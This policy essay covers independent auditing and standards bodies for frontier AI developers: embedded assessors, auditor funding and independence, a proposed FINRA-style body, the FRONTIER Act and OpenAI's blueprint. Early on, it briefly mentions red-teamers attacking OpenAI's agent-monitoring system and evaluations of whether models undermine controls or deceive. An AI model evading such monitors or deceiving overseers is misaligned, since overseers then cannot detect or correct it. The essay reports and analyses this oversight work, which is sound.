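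In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate, and decades of established procedure. Six people could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Even so, small teams can find important problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

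OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors on 16 November, each with a narrower task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

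Apollo's part comes closest to an audit because it starts with four specific claims. One is that models have not tried to undermine controls during internal use. A financial auditor likewise tests managers' claims in the accounts, such as the claim that the warehouse stock exists.

The terms give OpenAI a good deal of influence over the evidence. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably discourage an engineer who wanted to report a manager.

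Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Financial auditors also look for evidence beyond what employees tell them, but the company doesn't decide whether they may use what employees say. Apollo has some protection, because it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

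### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In a financial audit, the company pays the auditor, and an auditor who upsets the company's managers may lose the work. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit could have put $52 million in fees at risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted such consulting, but auditors still depend on their clients for fees. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after its auditor had approved its accounts for years.

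AI developers also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but it needs their permission to see anything confidential. An evaluator may soften its report to keep its access, just as an accountant might to keep a fee.

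Defenders of private auditing can reply that rules on access and rotation would limit this pressure. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the auditor found, and require the developer to explain any refusal in writing. Standard terms would also stop developers from shopping around for the least demanding auditor. Current terms are often vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without defining the word.

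Rotating auditors would help because an auditor who knows that another will soon check the same systems has less reason to overlook a problem. But a new team needs time to learn how a developer works, and there are few teams to choose from. In other fields, independence rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. If an auditor worked only for the Accord's six companies and charged them all the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees.

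Developers have discussed a measure that could make this dependence worse. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, to protect trade secrets, they considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, each would have only one such client. Applying it only to individual employees would protect secrets nearly as well and do less harm to independence.

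Some evidence suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

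The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come from the rechecking as much as from the payments. Smoke measurements are also easier to recheck than AI tests, because two competent teams might test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. Rechecking would work best for factual claims, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before release, which a second auditor could check from the original records in a few days.

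## A financial self-regulator as the model for an AI standards body

Somebody has to set the standards that auditors use and check the auditors' work. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning an organisation that could do both for frontier AI, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them.

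### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. It has more than 3,000 member firms.

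Suppose a broker manages $200,000 for a retired teacher and makes 250 trades in a year, charging $200 for each. The charges come to $50,000, so her investments have to gain 25% before she earns anything. FINRA has a rule against excessive trading, and generally treats yearly costs above 20% of an account's value as a sign of it. Its examiners can demand the firm's records and question the broker. FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay the teacher, and suspend or ban the broker. It can also expel the firm, which usually puts it out of business.

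The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve important changes to its rules. A broker punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024, an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

FINRA has many critics, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes several of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors. It labelled none in the first year of this scheme, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 candidates in public records. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check its data.

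### How the AI plan came about

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, started the discussion in July with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The essay proposed a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source developers on its board. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangers such as hacking and deception. Developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

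Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House considered a similar proposal that would have made the SEC the supervisor. But a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

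On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, the news site The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by early 2027.

SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided who could join, whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would share that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She knows the subject well, but METR might want SAFA to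 certify it as an auditor.

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The three companies therefore now have two overlapping plans for writing standards together.

### What only a law could supply

The table compares FINRA's powers with what is known of the plan for SAFA.

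| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who serve the public | Voluntary, with terms undecided | A duty to join |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves them | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Force over companies that never agreed to them |
| Examinations | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Certified auditors, and perhaps SAFA's own tests | Access that a company can't withdraw |
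| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not announced | Power to keep a model off the market |
| Supervision | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | None | A public agency that can overrule SAFA |

SAFA could obtain some of these powers by contract, if its members agreed in advance to open their records and pay fines. But a developer could leave SAFA and go on selling its models. Developers would have more reason to stay if large customers or insurers required membership.

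Voluntary standards can also prepare the way for a law. American electricity companies had only voluntary reliability standards when a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It took that disaster to persuade Congress, in 2005, to let a federal commission approve such standards and make them compulsory. Because of the industry's experience, the government didn't have to start from nothing.

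### Who pays for the standards?

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a body modelled on FINRA could work for AI if its founders first solve some difficult problems. One problem is independence. The analysis compares an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later collapsed.

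FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public representatives can develop conflicts of interest too. They propose that funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and that institutions with a record of serving the public interest carry out the tests.

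This separation is justifiably stricter than ordinary rules on auditor independence, because a biased standard undermines every audit that relies on it, not just those of one auditor's clients. The proposal does not say who would provide the neutral funding, and only the companies have offered to pay so far.

Having very few members makes the problem worse. If three companies split a budget of $300 million equally, one that left after an unfavourable report would take $100 million with it. Losing a typical member would barely affect FINRA's budget. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies commit money and access to their models for several years in the same agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one.

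The members would also judge their closest competitors. If SAFA delayed Google's next model by two months, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain customers. But each would know that its own model might be next, so all three might prefer a body that never delayed anyone. SAFA could reduce this problem by keeping company representatives out of decisions about particular models.

### Examinations that produce secrets

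An AI standards body could handle more dangerous information than FINRA, whose examiners might find that a broker cheated a client. Someone testing a frontier model might find a new way to shut down power stations, and the test report would then itself be dangerous. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

SAFA could become an unofficial branch of the intelligence services if it keeps too much secret, but the United States could end up learning about a dangerous capability from an enemy if SAFA tests too little. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure: a public rating, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. A small group with security clearances would use threat intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. SAFA would need the government's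 help to set this up, because only the government can grant clearances and share classified information.

### Rules that nobody has written yet

The teacher's case was fairly simple because FINRA already had a rule and the examiner could compare the charges with the size of her account. SAFA would have to write most of its rules before it could enforce them. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still calling for industrywide limits on AI development that would be based partly on how well models predict text. He did not specify where the first limit should be (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

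Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have the body certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring, and admit that its early findings are provisional. This accurately reflects the state of the science. But certifying processes does not settle how much risk is acceptable, and developers' safety frameworks have not settled that either.

Companies outside the group also worry about who will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies but not one that is about to reach it. Foreign governments may also hesitate to accept standards from an industry-funded American body. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

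Competitors that agree to delay products also risk breaking antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. SEC supervision gives brokers some protection from antitrust lawsuits when they follow approved rules. SAFA's members would not have this protection, so they might avoid the strictest standards for fear of being sued.

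### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have several licensed organisations, rather than one industry body, examine AI developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill came out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

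Under the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

- **Frontier developers**, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they do.
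- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. They must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough.

A model would be "good enough" if its anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Private verifiers would apply this standard using tests and methods they propose themselves. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry.

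Verifiers would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

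Applying the standard would be difficult. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another verifier estimates the chance at 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, so a developer would have reason to look for an optimistic verifier.

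The standard also has no upper limit on risk. If the expected benefits were $200 billion, the same calculation would allow a 15% chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The bill doesn't require verifiers to multiply probability by damage, so approval could depend on how cautious the verifier is. The bill also doesn't require any of the benefits to go to the people at risk.

The bill still has important advantages over SAFA. The largest developers could not opt out, verifiers would have a legal right to see what they need, and breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. A careless verifier might lose its licence but wouldn't have to compensate anyone.

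The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is still unclear what form the party's AI policy will take.

### OpenAI's blueprint

Three months before it confirmed the work on SAFA, OpenAI proposed a larger role for government. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. The paper calls on Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it more money, better pay for experts and access to classified computers.

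Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect developers from endless delays, but a shortage of government staff could let a dangerous model through.

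OpenAI also proposes yearly audits and regular technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. It wants these assessments to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, which tests before public release could miss. The federal rules would build on state laws such as California's SB 53 but replace state laws on the same risks.

The blueprint and SAFA could be compatible if SAFA drafted standards and CAISI decided whether to adopt them. But a SAFA without government oversight would leave the companies with the decisions that OpenAI wanted governments to make. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than either proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants an agency like the FAA, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

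### Is a voluntary start good enough?

Supporters of Hassabis's approach can argue that it is the quickest way to begin. The companies have the money and many of the best-qualified people, and a voluntary body can change its tests every few months without waiting for Congress. If the first tests are poor, it's also better to find out before the law makes every developer depend on them.

Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the system compulsory. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, rejects self-regulation altogether because of the conflicts of interest.

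Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the Accord on similar grounds. Its author helped negotiate national-security agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's main commitments are things the signatories "believe" they "should" do. A government lawyer would strike out that wording because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise.

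Bengio's objection seems the most useful, because SAFA's founders could act on it now. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust", but did not say who would decide that they had. If the companies decided, they could keep asking for another year of trials. To prevent this, the founders could publish the criteria for success before the first test, let an outside body judge the results, and set a date by which they would ask Congress to make the tests compulsory.
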